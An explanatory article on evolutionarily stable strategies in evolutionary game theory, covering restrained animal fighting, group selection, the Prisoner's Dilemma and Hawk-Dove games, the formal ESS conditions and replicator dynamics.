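# Evolutionarily Stable Strategies: How Cooperation and Altruism Can Persist Without Rational Calculation

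## The puzzle of restraint and altruism, and what it means for an animal to play a game

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a way of behaving that natural selection cannot replace with a rare alternative once nearly every member of a population follows it. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973 in a paper about fights between animals. Biologists soon applied it to sex ratios, signalling, parental care and cooperation, and economists and philosophers have since used it to study human customs. The idea is part of evolutionary game theory, which treats encounters between organisms as games in which strategies spread through reproduction rather than reasoning. It can therefore help explain how creatures that cannot reason about their interests come to spare their rivals or help their neighbours, and why they continue to do so.

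### Fights that stop short

*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) opens with examples of fights that look half-hearted. In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash and push their antlers together, but do not attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The Arabian oryx's horns are so long and point so far backward that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight with them. According to a review in the London Review of Books, Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology (the study of animal behaviour), described similar restraint in a cichlid fish. Two males display side by side, then beat their tails, then grip each other by the mouth and pull. If one is ready for the mouth-pulling too early, it thrusts at its rival's unprotected side but stops before its teeth touch the skin.

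Restraint is not universal. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, as Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology*, and the reviewer thought Lorenz had exaggerated how common harmless fighting is. But restraint is common enough to need explaining. A male that wins a fight gains mates, rank or territory, and so leaves more offspring than the loser. A snake that used its fangs would seem to beat snakes that only wrestle. Its offspring would inherit the habit, so after enough generations every snake should bite.

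For a long time the accepted answer was that restraint is good for the species. The biologist Julian Huxley argued in 1956 that dangerous weapons are rare in such fights because their use "would militate against the survival of the species". In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) took this to be the most common opinion. Lorenz thought the same. The explanation depends on group selection, in which some groups outlast others because of how their members behave. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the fullest case for it in 1962, using birth rates as his example. He argued that groups whose members breed as fast as they can exhaust their food and die out, while groups that hold back their births survive, so restraint spreads.

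Group selection has trouble preserving restraint because an animal that breeds at full speed among restrained neighbours eats the food they leave and raises more young than they do. Its descendants take over the group, and some move to other groups, where the same thing happens. For restraint to survive, whole groups must die out fast enough to offset the ground it loses within groups every generation. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) reviews the work that turned biologists against group selection in the 1960s and 1970s. Maynard Smith calculated that it fails if each group sends out more than one migrant that breeds successfully elsewhere. Field studies by the ornithologist David Lack and others found that animals reproduced at the rate that gave them the most offspring over a lifetime, with no sign of the restraint Wynne-Edwards had expected.

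Maynard Smith and Price thought group selection was effective only in rather special circumstances, which made it a poor candidate for explaining the horns, antlers and fighting habits of so many species. Theorists later used the term for a different process, in which animals interact in small groups for part of their lives and then mix again. Cooperation can spread under those conditions. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, derived the same formula for a result about sex ratios from group selection and from selection through benefits to relatives. Maynard Smith and Price's objection therefore applies to the older claim that animals act for the good of the population or the species. Without that claim, a biologist has to explain why a buck spares an opponent's exposed flank by finding what the buck itself gains.

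### Fitness, cooperation and altruism

An individual's fitness is its reproductive success, which biologists often measure as the number of its offspring that survive to adulthood. In 1964, the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton classified social behaviours by how they change the fitness of the animal that acts and the animal affected. West and colleagues set out his scheme as follows, adding their own term, mutual benefit, for behaviour that benefits both.

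| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

Cooperation covers more than one category in the table. West and colleagues use the word for behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. An elephant's dung feeds the dung beetle, but elephants would produce it even if there were no beetles, so this is not cooperation. Two species of bacteria that happen to live on each other's waste are not cooperating either, but one of them would be if it evolved to make more waste because this helped its partner thrive and produce more in return.

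Altruism is the narrower case in which the actor's own fitness falls. The loss has to hold over a lifetime. An animal that gives up food today and gets more back next month has gained overall, which is why West and colleagues object to the name "reciprocal altruism", the biologist Robert Trivers's term for help that animals exchange in turn. The actor must also have fewer offspring than it would otherwise have had, not just fewer than a companion. Suppose that animals live in pairs, and that one of them can give up *x* to produce 3*x*, which the pair shares equally. A lone contributor gets back 1.5*x* and ends up 0.5*x* ahead, while its idle partner ends up 1.5*x* ahead. Some theorists call the contributor weakly altruistic because it does worse than its partner. But it does better than it would have done by contributing nothing, and the same holds if its partner contributes too (2*x* against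 1.5*x*), so a gene for contributing would spread without any sacrifice.

These definitions do not refer to motives. A mother who exhausts herself for her young out of devotion is not an altruist in the biological sense, because her offspring count towards her fitness. A sterile worker ant that dies defending its nest is an altruist, whether or not it feels anything. Similarly, a person may give out of pure kindness and still benefit over a lifetime from a good reputation. Biologists distinguish a proximate explanation of a behaviour, the mechanism or feeling that produces it, from an ultimate explanation, the effect on survival and reproduction that led selection to preserve it. Evidence that an act increases an individual's number of offspring therefore does not show whether the act was sincere.

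The buck that spares its rival's flank benefits the rival, but it is an altruist only if its restraint leaves it with fewer offspring in the long run. Maynard Smith and Price argued that restraint generally does not have this effect, because an animal that attacks in earnest risks being attacked in return.

### Games, strategies and payoffs

That argument depends on what other animals do, which is what makes it a problem for game theory. Maynard Smith (1982), in the *Introduction* to *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, illustrated the distinction with soaring birds. To understand the shape of their wings, a biologist needs to know about air, lift, drag and the limits of feathers, and can ignore the other birds. To understand how far young birds should travel before they settle, the biologist has to know how far the others travel, since they are the competitors and possible mates. Problems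 like wing shape have a best design, but in problems like dispersal the best behaviour depends on how common each behaviour is in the population.

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the strategies available to them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In biology, a payoff is the effect of an encounter on the animal's fitness. A strategy is a rule that specifies what the animal does in each situation, or the probability of each action it might take. "Wrestle; if bitten, bite back; if wounded, leave" would be a strategy for a snake, and a snake could follow it without knowing it has one. Evolutionary models usually assume that offspring inherit their parents' rule, so a rule that gives higher payoffs than the others becomes more common.

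The main solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Some games have a Nash equilibrium only in mixed strategies, in which players choose among actions with fixed probabilities. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have won by showing the other side. In equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal chances.

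The Prisoner's Dilemma has drawn more attention than any other game in the study of cooperation. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoff to the player on the left, with the letters theorists use for the four outcomes.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
| **Defect** | *T* = 5 | *P* = 1 |

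If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better in either case, so cooperating is strictly dominated, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Each then gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. The same result holds for any payoffs in the order *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Theorists usually add that *R* must exceed the average of *T* and *S*, so that players who meet repeatedly cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

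In a large population whose members meet at random, the trap arises without anyone choosing. If a fraction *p* of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3*p* per encounter on average, and a defector earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The defector earns 1 + *p* more, whatever the value of *p*. Selection therefore removes the cooperators, and the average payoff falls from 3, when all cooperate, to 1, when none do. Wynne-Edwards's argument failed for this reason. Although a group of cooperators prospers more than a group of defectors, defectors prosper more than cooperators within any mixed group.

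A special case, the donation game, fits many kinds of help in nature. A cooperator bears a cost *c* to give its partner a larger benefit *b*, while a defector does nothing.

| | Partner helps | Partner does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| **Do nothing** | *b* | 0 |

Here *T* = *b*, *R* = *b* − *c*, *P* = 0 and *S* = −*c*, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever *b* > *c* > 0. An animal that doesn't help does better by exactly *c*, whether or not its partner helps. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't fit this pattern, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Helping can last only if something beyond the single encounter makes up for *c*.

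### Players who reason and players who do not

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory in 1944 as a theory of economic behaviour. Its classical form makes strong assumptions about the players, which J. McKenzie Alexander describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002). Players must have consistent preferences, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. In experiments, people often violate this rule by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Players must also have preferences over every possible gamble on the outcomes, because theorists use choices between gambles to assign numbers, called utilities, to preferences.

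Players must also know which game they are in, and theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone is, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*, Alexander illustrates this assumption with a game in which each member of a group names a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to half the average wins. Half the average can never exceed 50, so no rational player names more than 50. If everyone knows that, nobody names more than 25, and repeating this reasoning brings everyone down to 0. Real players name numbers well above 0 at first, and approach 0 only when they play again. The Prisoner's Dilemma requires less of its players, because defecting is the better choice whatever the partner does, so a player doesn't need to know how the partner thinks.

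In a 1997 interview with Richard Dawkins, Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, Maynard Smith contrasted his approach with classical game theory. Classical game theorists ask what a reasonable man would do if he can assume that his opponent is reasonable too. Maynard Smith said that an animal is "probably as thick as two planks", so there is no point in crediting it with cleverness. Rather than have the player work out a best reply, he asked whether a mutant, a rare individual with a different strategy, would do better against the population than its members do against one another. In his approach, selection over many generations replaces deliberation, and the mixture of opponents an animal actually meets replaces a player's beliefs about its opponent.

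Nash saw that an equilibrium need not come from reasoning. In a part of his doctoral thesis that went unpublished at the time, quoted in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005), he supposed that players drawn from large populations only learn from experience which actions work best, and concluded that their average behaviour would still form an equilibrium. Biologists dropped the learning as well. When they speak of an animal's "decision", they are using shorthand. Maynard Smith's rule for such shorthand was that anyone who reaches a hypothesis through a human analogy must be able to restate it as a population model or else drop it.

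Using animals as the players instead of people also settles a problem about payoffs. A game has to measure everything at stake on one scale, and in 1974 Maynard Smith asked how anyone could put money on the same scale as injury or death. For people, the numbers stand for the satisfaction of desires, and it is hard to say how much of one desire balances another. He argued that for animals the difficulty disappears, at least in principle, because food, wounds, lost time and death all change the number of offspring an animal can expect, and that number can serve as the scale. In the *Preface* to his 1982 book he called utility "a somewhat artificial and uncomfortable concept" and found it paradoxical that game theory had turned out easier to apply to biology than to economics. Fitness also allows one animal's payoff to be compared with another's, which matters because selection depends on differences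 in fitness between animals.

Payoffs can be measured in principle, but Maynard Smith and Price chose the ones in their model, 60 for a win and −100 for a serious injury, without measuring them in any species. Payoffs also need careful definition. Maynard Smith noted that the value of winning a piece of food is the energy the loser has to spend to find another like it, not the energy in the food itself. The value of a territory is the difference between the number of young a bird can raise there and the number it could raise in the next best place.

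### Where the idea came from

The reasoning behind evolutionarily stable strategies predates the term. In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher used the number of grandchildren parents have to explain why many species produce about as many males as females, even those in which most males never mate, such as northern elephant seals. When females are in excess, the average son leaves more young than the average daughter, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren, and the excess shrinks. The reverse holds when males are in excess. In 1967 Hamilton extended the argument to cases in which relatives compete for mates, and looked for an "unbeatable" sex ratio, one that no individual could do better by departing from. Richard Lewontin had explicitly applied game theory to evolution in 1961, but he treated a whole species as the player, seeking the best chance of survival in the worst conditions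 it might face. Maynard Smith remarked that this was group selection again.

Price came to the question of fighting from outside biology. He had worked for years on a book about the Cold War, and Leimar and McNamara suggest that theories of nuclear deterrence gave him the idea that the threat of retaliation can keep a conflict limited. According to Oren Harman's *Birth of the first ESS* (2011), he sent a paper called "Antlers, Intraspecific Combat, and Altruism" to *Nature* in August 1968, and Maynard Smith refereed it. In Web of Stories' *My first encounters with game theory, courtesy of George Price*, Maynard Smith recalled that the paper was fifty pages long and correctly argued that animals avoid escalating fights because their opponents might hit back. *Nature* would have taken a shorter version, but Price never sent one. Maynard Smith spent three months in Chicago turning the argument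 into mathematics, found no published paper to cite, and tracked Price down in London, where they agreed to write one together.

Maynard Smith gave differing accounts of who deserves credit for the ESS. In 1972 he wrote that if there was anything in the idea, the credit should go to Price. In 1997, in Web of Stories' *Publishing a paper with George Price*, he said that he himself had brought in game theory and defined an ESS, and that Price's argument had been purely verbal. Frank warns against taking the 1972 tribute too literally, but he also found that Price's 1969 grant proposal already discussed the evolutionary stability of behaviour.

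## The definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy

In 1973, Maynard Smith and Price formally defined an ESS by two conditions on payoffs. These conditions account for encounters between mutants, which can happen once there are several of them.

### Deriving the two conditions

Suppose that nearly every animal in a large population follows a strategy *I*, the resident, and that a small fraction *ε* follows a mutant strategy *J*. The animals meet in pairs at random. Let E(*J*, *I*) stand for the payoff to an animal that plays *J* against one that plays *I*, and likewise for the other combinations. Every animal, resident or mutant, meets a resident with probability 1 − *ε* and a mutant with probability *ε*, so the average payoffs are:

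- resident: (1 − *ε*) E(*I*, *I*) + *ε* E(*I*, *J*)
- mutant: (1 − *ε*) E(*J*, *I*) + *ε* E(*J*, *J*)

Subtracting the mutant's average from the resident's gives the resident's advantage:

(1 − *ε*) [E(*I*, *I*) − E(*J*, *I*)] + *ε* [E(*I*, *J*) − E(*J*, *J*)]

Selection removes the mutant if this quantity is positive. When *ε* is close to zero, almost all meetings are with residents, so the first bracket decides the matter unless it is exactly zero. In that case the second bracket decides. A strategy *I* is therefore an ESS if, for every other strategy *J*, one of these conditions holds:

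1. E(*I*, *I*) > E(*J*, *I*): the resident does better against residents than the mutant does.
2. E(*I*, *I*) = E(*J*, *I*) and E(*I*, *J*) > E(*J*, *J*): the two tie against residents, and the resident does better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

Maynard Smith derived the conditions this way in 1974. If a mutant earns more against residents than residents earn against each other, neither condition holds and the mutant spreads from the start, however badly mutants do against each other.

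The second condition guards against genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is caused by luck in survival and breeding. Selection does not act against a rare mutant that does as well as the residents, and Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that its numbers may rise by chance until mutants often meet each other. If the second condition holds, the resident's advantage is *ε* times a positive number, so selection against the mutants grows stronger as they become more common. If mutants do better with each other than residents do with them, selection starts to favour the mutants as soon as drift has produced a few.

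Retaliator, a strategy that Maynard Smith and Price called an ESS in their 1973 paper, does not meet this definition. It was one of five fighting rules in their computer simulation of contests. A Retaliator fights harmlessly unless its opponent attacks in earnest, in which case it hits back. Another rule, Mouse, also fights harmlessly but flees a serious attack. When only these two rules are present, nobody attacks, so they behave identically and each earns 29 against itself and against the other. Because Mouse ties with Retaliator in both comparisons, the second condition fails and Mice can become more common by drift. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that once Mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, Retaliator gives way to a rule that tests its opponents with occasional attacks. Tit for Tat, the best-known rule for repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, has a similar weakness.

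### Hawks and Doves

Maynard Smith later reduced these contests to two strategies. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, traces the resulting Hawk–Dove game to a paper of 1976. Two animals compete for something worth *V*. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove retreats at once if its opponent attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning *V* or suffering an injury that costs *C*, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. A Hawk takes everything from a Dove, and two Doves share. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, the payoffs to the player on the left are:

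| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

Neither pure strategy is an ESS, because each earns more than the other when it is rare. In a population of Hawks, each resident earns −3, while a mutant Dove earns 0 by staying out of fights. In a population of Doves, each resident earns 2, while a mutant Hawk earns 4.

That leaves mixed strategies. If opponents play Hawk a fraction *h* of the time, playing Hawk earns −3*h* + 4(1 − *h*), or 4 − 7*h*, and playing Dove earns 2(1 − *h*), or 2 − 2*h*. Both earn 1.2 when *h* = 0.4. At any other value of *h*, one act earns more than the other, so a mutant that always chose it would beat the residents. The only candidate for an ESS is therefore to play Hawk 40 per cent of the time, which is *V*/*C*.

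Because both acts earn 1.2 against this strategy, every mixture of them earns 1.2 too. Every mutant ties with the residents, and stability depends entirely on the second condition. Take a mutant that plays Hawk with probability *q*. An animal that faces this mutant earns 4 − 7*q* by playing Hawk and 2 − 2*q* by playing Dove. The resident therefore earns

0.4(4 − 7*q*) + 0.6(2 − 2*q*) = 2.8 − 4*q*

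against the mutant, and the mutant earns

*q*(4 − 7*q*) + (1 − *q*)(2 − 2*q*) = 2 − 5*q*²

against its own kind. The difference is 0.8 − 4*q* + 5*q*², which equals 5(0.4 − *q*)². A square is never negative, and this one is zero only when *q* = 0.4, that is, when the mutant is the same as the resident. Against pure Hawks the resident's advantage is 1.8, because it avoids most of the fights that Hawks have with each other. Against pure Doves it is 0.8, because it sometimes takes the whole prize where two Doves would share it.

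If everyone played Dove, the average payoff would be 2 per encounter, compared with 1.2 in the stable population. The difference comes from the 16 per cent of encounters (0.4 × 0.4) in which two Hawks meet and one is injured. An all-Dove population is not stable, however, because a Hawk in it would do even better. More severe injuries raise the stable population's average payoff because they make Hawk play rarer. If *C* rises from 10 to 20, the stable share of Hawk play falls from 40 to 20 per cent and the average payoff rises to 1.6.

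Maynard Smith noted that a stable mixture of Hawk and Dove can take two forms. Every animal may play Hawk in 40 per cent of its contests, or 40 per cent of the animals may always play Hawk while the rest always play Dove. An observer could distinguish the two by following individuals from contest to contest, but not by recording single contests.

If the value of the prize, *V*, is at least as large as the loss from an injury, *C*, Hawk is an ESS by itself. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 2, two Hawks get 1 each, and a Dove that meets a Hawk gets 0. The payoffs are then ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with Dove as cooperation.

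### ESS and Nash equilibrium

A strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself when no other strategy earns more against it. Every ESS has this property, since each condition rules out a mutant that does better against residents. A Nash equilibrium is strict if any player who changes strategy alone does worse. When both players use the same strategy in a strict equilibrium, that strategy satisfies the first condition against every mutant, so it is an ESS.

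Always defecting is an ESS in a single Prisoner's Dilemma because cooperating is strictly dominated, so a mutant that cooperates even some of the time does worse. It is the only ESS because a defector does better against any strategy that cooperates with positive probability than that strategy does against itself.

The Hawk–Dove mixture is an ESS but not a strict equilibrium, because every other strategy does as well against the mixture as the mixture does against itself. No mixed ESS is a strict equilibrium, because all the acts in the mixture must earn the same. If one act earned more, a mutant that used only that act would do better than the residents.

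Some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this game, with the payoff to the player on the left:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 |

If everyone plays B, a single mutant that switches to A earns 1 like everyone else, so B is a Nash equilibrium with itself. But two A mutants that meet earn 2 each. If a fraction *ε* of the population plays A, A players earn 1 + *ε* on average and B players earn 1, so selection spreads A through the population.

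A weakly dominates B, because B never does better than A and sometimes does worse. No weakly dominated strategy can be an ESS. A mutant playing the dominating strategy does at least as well against residents as a resident does. If it does better, the first condition fails. If it ties, the second condition fails, because the mutant also does at least as well against mutants as a resident does. Evolutionary stability therefore excludes some strategies that a Nash equilibrium allows.

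Other Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable because they require the two players to use different strategies. In the Hawk–Dove game, it is a Nash equilibrium for one player to always play Hawk and the other to always play Dove, since the Hawk would earn 2 instead of 4 by switching, and the Dove would earn −3 instead of 0. But in a population where any animal may meet any other and nothing distinguishes them, an animal cannot know which of the two strategies it is supposed to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the game has no Nash equilibria in pure strategies, which is true only of equilibria in which both players use the same strategy.

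### How many mutants a resident strategy can withstand

If the two conditions hold, residents do better than mutants when mutants are sufficiently rare. How rare depends on the game. Suppose that two animals gain only if they do the same thing, and earn 2 each if both play A, 1 each if both play B, and nothing if they differ. Each strategy is the only best reply to itself, so both are ESSs. In a population of B players invaded by a fraction *ε* of A players, the residents earn 1 − *ε* on average and the mutants earn 2*ε*. The residents do better as long as *ε* is below one third, a threshold called the invasion barrier. A few A players would therefore die out, although everyone would earn twice as much if the whole population switched to A.

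The Hawk–Dove game has the highest possible barrier. Mutants and residents do equally well against residents, so the residents' overall advantage is *ε* times 5(0.4 − *q*)², which is positive for every *ε* above zero. Defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also resist any share of cooperators.

An ESS could in principle have a barrier against each mutant and still be unsafe, if some mutants had barriers of one in a thousand, others one in a million, and so on without limit. However large the population, a single animal with the wrong mutation would then exceed some barrier. This cannot happen in a game with finitely many pure strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the result, which it credits to a 1979 paper, as an equivalence between three properties of a strategy:

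- It is an ESS.
- It has a uniform invasion barrier, a single threshold below which every kind of mutant does worse than the residents.
- It is locally superior, which means that it does better against any strategy sufficiently similar to it than that strategy does against itself.

*A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund, 1979) gives a short argument for local superiority. When a few mutants enter a resident population, the population's average strategy *x* is mostly the resident strategy with a little of the mutant's, so its payoff in that population lies between theirs. The resident therefore does better than *x* exactly when it does better than the mutant, and any strategy close to the resident can arise as such an average.

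In the game where animals gain by matching, take a strategy that plays A with a small probability *r* and B otherwise. It earns 2*r*² + (1 − *r*)² against itself, and pure B earns 1 − *r* against it. B does better when *r* is below one third, which is also the invasion barrier. Local superiority is useful because it can be checked without considering a particular invasion. It also makes it easier to prove that populations near an ESS move towards it under the replicator dynamics, the standard equations for how strategies spread.

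### Games with several ESSs, and games with none

When a game has several ESSs, Maynard Smith pointed out, the population's initial composition determines which one it reaches. A theorem of D. T. Bishop and Chris Cannings, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Evolutionarily stable strategy*, states that if one ESS mixes certain acts, no other ESS of the same game can consist only of acts from that mixture. Any other strategy built from those acts does as well as the ESS against a population playing the ESS. The second condition then requires the ESS to do better against that strategy than the strategy does against itself, so the strategy isn't a Nash equilibrium and can't be an ESS. Therefore, the 40 per cent mixture is the only ESS of the Hawk–Dove game, and a game with finitely many acts has finitely many ESSs.

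Every game with finitely many pure strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium, but John Haigh, a mathematician at Sussex, showed in an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper that some have no ESS. With two pure strategies there is always an ESS, except in the trivial case where an animal's own choice never affects its payoff. A strategy that does better against itself than the other does against it is an ESS. If neither strategy does, each does at least as well as the other when rare. If both do strictly better when rare, a mixture is stable. In the Hawk–Dove game, Dove's advantage against Hawks is 3 and Hawk's advantage against Doves is 2, so the stable share of Hawk is 2/(3 + 2), or 0.4. If only one does strictly better when rare and the other ties, the one that does better is an ESS by the second condition.

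A game with three strategies may have no evolutionarily stable strategy. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, suppose a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A population that always plays Rock gives way to Paper, Paper gives way to Scissors, and Scissors gives way to Rock. The only Nash equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Every strategy earns 0 against this mixture, so a Rock mutant ties with the residents. The second condition fails because the mixture does no better against Rock than Rock does against itself, so selection neither removes the Rock mutants nor helps them.

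Haigh's example fails more decisively. The payoffs to the strategy on the left are:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Strategy 2** | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Strategy 3** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Each pure strategy can be invaded by another, as in Rock–Paper–Scissors. Strategy 2 earns 5 against strategy 1, which earns 4 against itself. Strategy 3 invades strategy 2 by 4 to 3, and strategy 1 invades strategy 3 by 5 to 3. No mixture of two strategies can be an equilibrium, because one of the two earns more than the other against either of them. The only remaining candidate plays strategies 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 11/37, 17/37 and 9/37. All three strategies earn 106/37, about 2.9, against that mixture. But the mixture earns only 82/37, about 2.2, against strategy 3, while strategy 3 earns 3 against itself. Mutants that play strategy 3 therefore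 do better than the residents once they meet each other. The mixture would fail even a weaker version of the second condition that let the mutant tie.

Maynard Smith reported that a simulated population playing a game of this kind cycled without settling down. This did not trouble him much, because every game he and his colleagues had devised to represent a biological process had an ESS. But Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) later wrote in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that "many interesting games have no ESS".

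Some of these games are stable in a looser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one with four strategies, in which two earn 1 against every opponent and the other two earn 1/2. Neither of the better strategies is an ESS, because a population playing one can drift to the other. But any mixture of them drives out the two worse ones. Theorists call the set of these mixtures an evolutionarily stable set, because its members can replace one another by chance but can't be replaced by anything outside it.

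### What the definition assumes

The derivation assumes that animals meet at random, so residents and mutants have the same chance, *ε*, of meeting a mutant. When relatives live close together, a mutant is more likely than a resident to meet another mutant, and a rare strategy can then benefit from how its users treat one another. The derivation also assumes a population large enough for *ε* to be as small as required. In a group of twenty, a single mutant makes up 5 per cent, and its strategy can spread by chance even when its payoff is lower.

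It also assumes that only one kind of mutant is present at a time, which matters even when all the mutants are rare. Suppose that 94 per cent of a population plays the stable Hawk–Dove mixture, 1 per cent always plays Hawk and 5 per cent always plays Dove. Animals play Hawk in 38.6 per cent of their contests, slightly less than the stable 40 per cent. Hawk therefore earns about 1.30, the resident mixture 1.26 and Dove 1.23. The pure Hawks do better than the residents, although they would have done worse if they were the only mutants. On average, the mutants still earn less than the residents. Van Cleve considers this assumption one of the harder ones to relax, because the usual mathematical tools cannot handle several mutants invading at once.

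The definition also leaves out genetics. The handbook chapter *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Cressman and Apaloo, 2016) traces this simplification to Maynard Smith's phrase "like begets like". Each animal passes its strategy on unchanged, and the number of animals with that strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff. That describes organisms that copy themselves, but sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in every generation. Suppose one gene controls how often an animal plays Hawk, and its existing variants produce animals that do so 0, 10 or 20 per cent of the time. No combination of these variants can give the stable 40 per cent.

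The evolutionary theorists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, among others, found that such obstacles matter less over longer periods, because new mutations keep appearing. Van Cleve describes their result for large, randomly mating populations in which two genes influence a choice between two acts. If a population resists every new mutation, its average behaviour is an ESS. This supports what the biologist Alan Grafen called the phenotypic gambit, the assumption that biologists can work out which behaviour will evolve without knowing the genes behind it. The support is weaker for games with three or more acts.

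The same result relies on payoffs being averages. An animal that plays Hawk 40 per cent of the time and Dove otherwise, for example, earns 40 per cent of a Hawk's payoff plus 60 per cent of a Dove's. Averaging works for probabilities of acting, but it need not work for traits such as body size, because a medium-sized animal's payoff may not be halfway between those of a large and a small one.

Finally, whether a strategy counts as an ESS depends on which alternatives the biologist considers. Doves, for example, would persist in a population where no Hawk ever arose. A claim that a strategy is stable covers only the mutants considered, and a new mutant that responds differently to its opponent can overturn it.

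## How selection moves a population towards a stable strategy, or keeps it from one

Selection maintains an ESS once a population has adopted it. To find out whether a population that starts with a different mix of strategies will reach the ESS, a theorist has to describe how each strategy's share changes over time.

### The replicator equation

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, gave the description that theorists still use most. In their model, each animal plays one pure strategy for life and has offspring that play the same one. If *n* animals play a strategy and each adds *r* new animals per unit of time, their number grows at the rate *rn*. The population as a whole grows at the average rate, so a strategy gains ground only if its users multiply faster than average. Taylor and Jonker took a strategy's payoff against the current population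 as its growth rate. With *x* for the strategy's share of the population, this gives the replicator equation:

rate of change of *x* = *x* × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff in the population)

Because *x* multiplies everything on the right, a strategy that nobody plays can't spread until a mutation supplies its first user.

With only two strategies, the right-hand side simplifies to *x*(1 − *x*) times the difference between their payoffs. In the Hawk–Dove game with *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, that is *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 5*x*), where *x* is the share of Hawks. The table shows the result if each unit of payoff adds 1 per cent to an animal's growth rate per generation.

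| Share of Hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Change in the share per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 | +0.135 points |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.6 | +0.16 points |
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.4 | +0.105 points |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.24 points |

A population that starts with 10 per cent Hawks has 20 per cent after about 65 generations, 30 per cent after 140 and 39 per cent after 340. The change slows as the population approaches the stable share of 40 per cent, because the difference in payoff between Hawks and Doves shrinks. In a population that starts with 60 per cent Hawks, their share falls towards the same 40 per cent. The average payoff in the population that started at 10 per cent drops from 1.95 to 1.2. Hawks spread because they do better than Doves, even though their spread makes everyone worse off.

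### Stable mixtures and populations of randomisers

Every ESS attracts nearby populations in this way. Taylor and Jonker proved it for all but some borderline cases, and Hofbauer and his co-authors proved the rest a year later. They multiplied the shares of the strategies together, after raising each share to the power of its probability in the ESS. For Hawks and Doves the product is *x*^0.4 × (1 − *x*)^0.6, which is 0.37 when 10 per cent are Hawks and peaks at 0.51 when 40 per cent are. The product grows whenever the ESS would earn more against the current population than the population earns against itself. Local superiority guarantees this near any ESS, so a population that starts nearby converges on the ESS. In the Hawk–Dove game the difference between the two payoffs is 5(0.4 − *x*)², which is positive except at 40 per cent Hawks, so the population converges from any starting point that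 includes both types.

The equation describes fixed types, so it leads to a population in which 40 per cent of the animals always play Hawk and none randomises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a mixture an evolutionarily stable state, to distinguish it from a strategy that a single animal could follow. In a game with two pure strategies the difference hardly matters, since the mixture of types attracts nearby populations exactly when the randomising strategy is an ESS. Taylor and Jonker found that with three strategies the two can come apart. Their example has these payoffs to the strategy on the left:

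| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Strategy 2** | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Strategy 3** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

If opponents play the strategies in the proportions 15 : 11 : 9, each strategy earns 86/35, or about 2.46. Suppose every animal randomises in these proportions, and a mutant plays strategy 1 with probability 18/35, strategy 2 with probability 17/35 and strategy 3 never. Mutants and residents earn the same against residents. Against mutants, though, mutants earn 2.26 and residents 2.24, so the mixture fails the second condition and is not an ESS.

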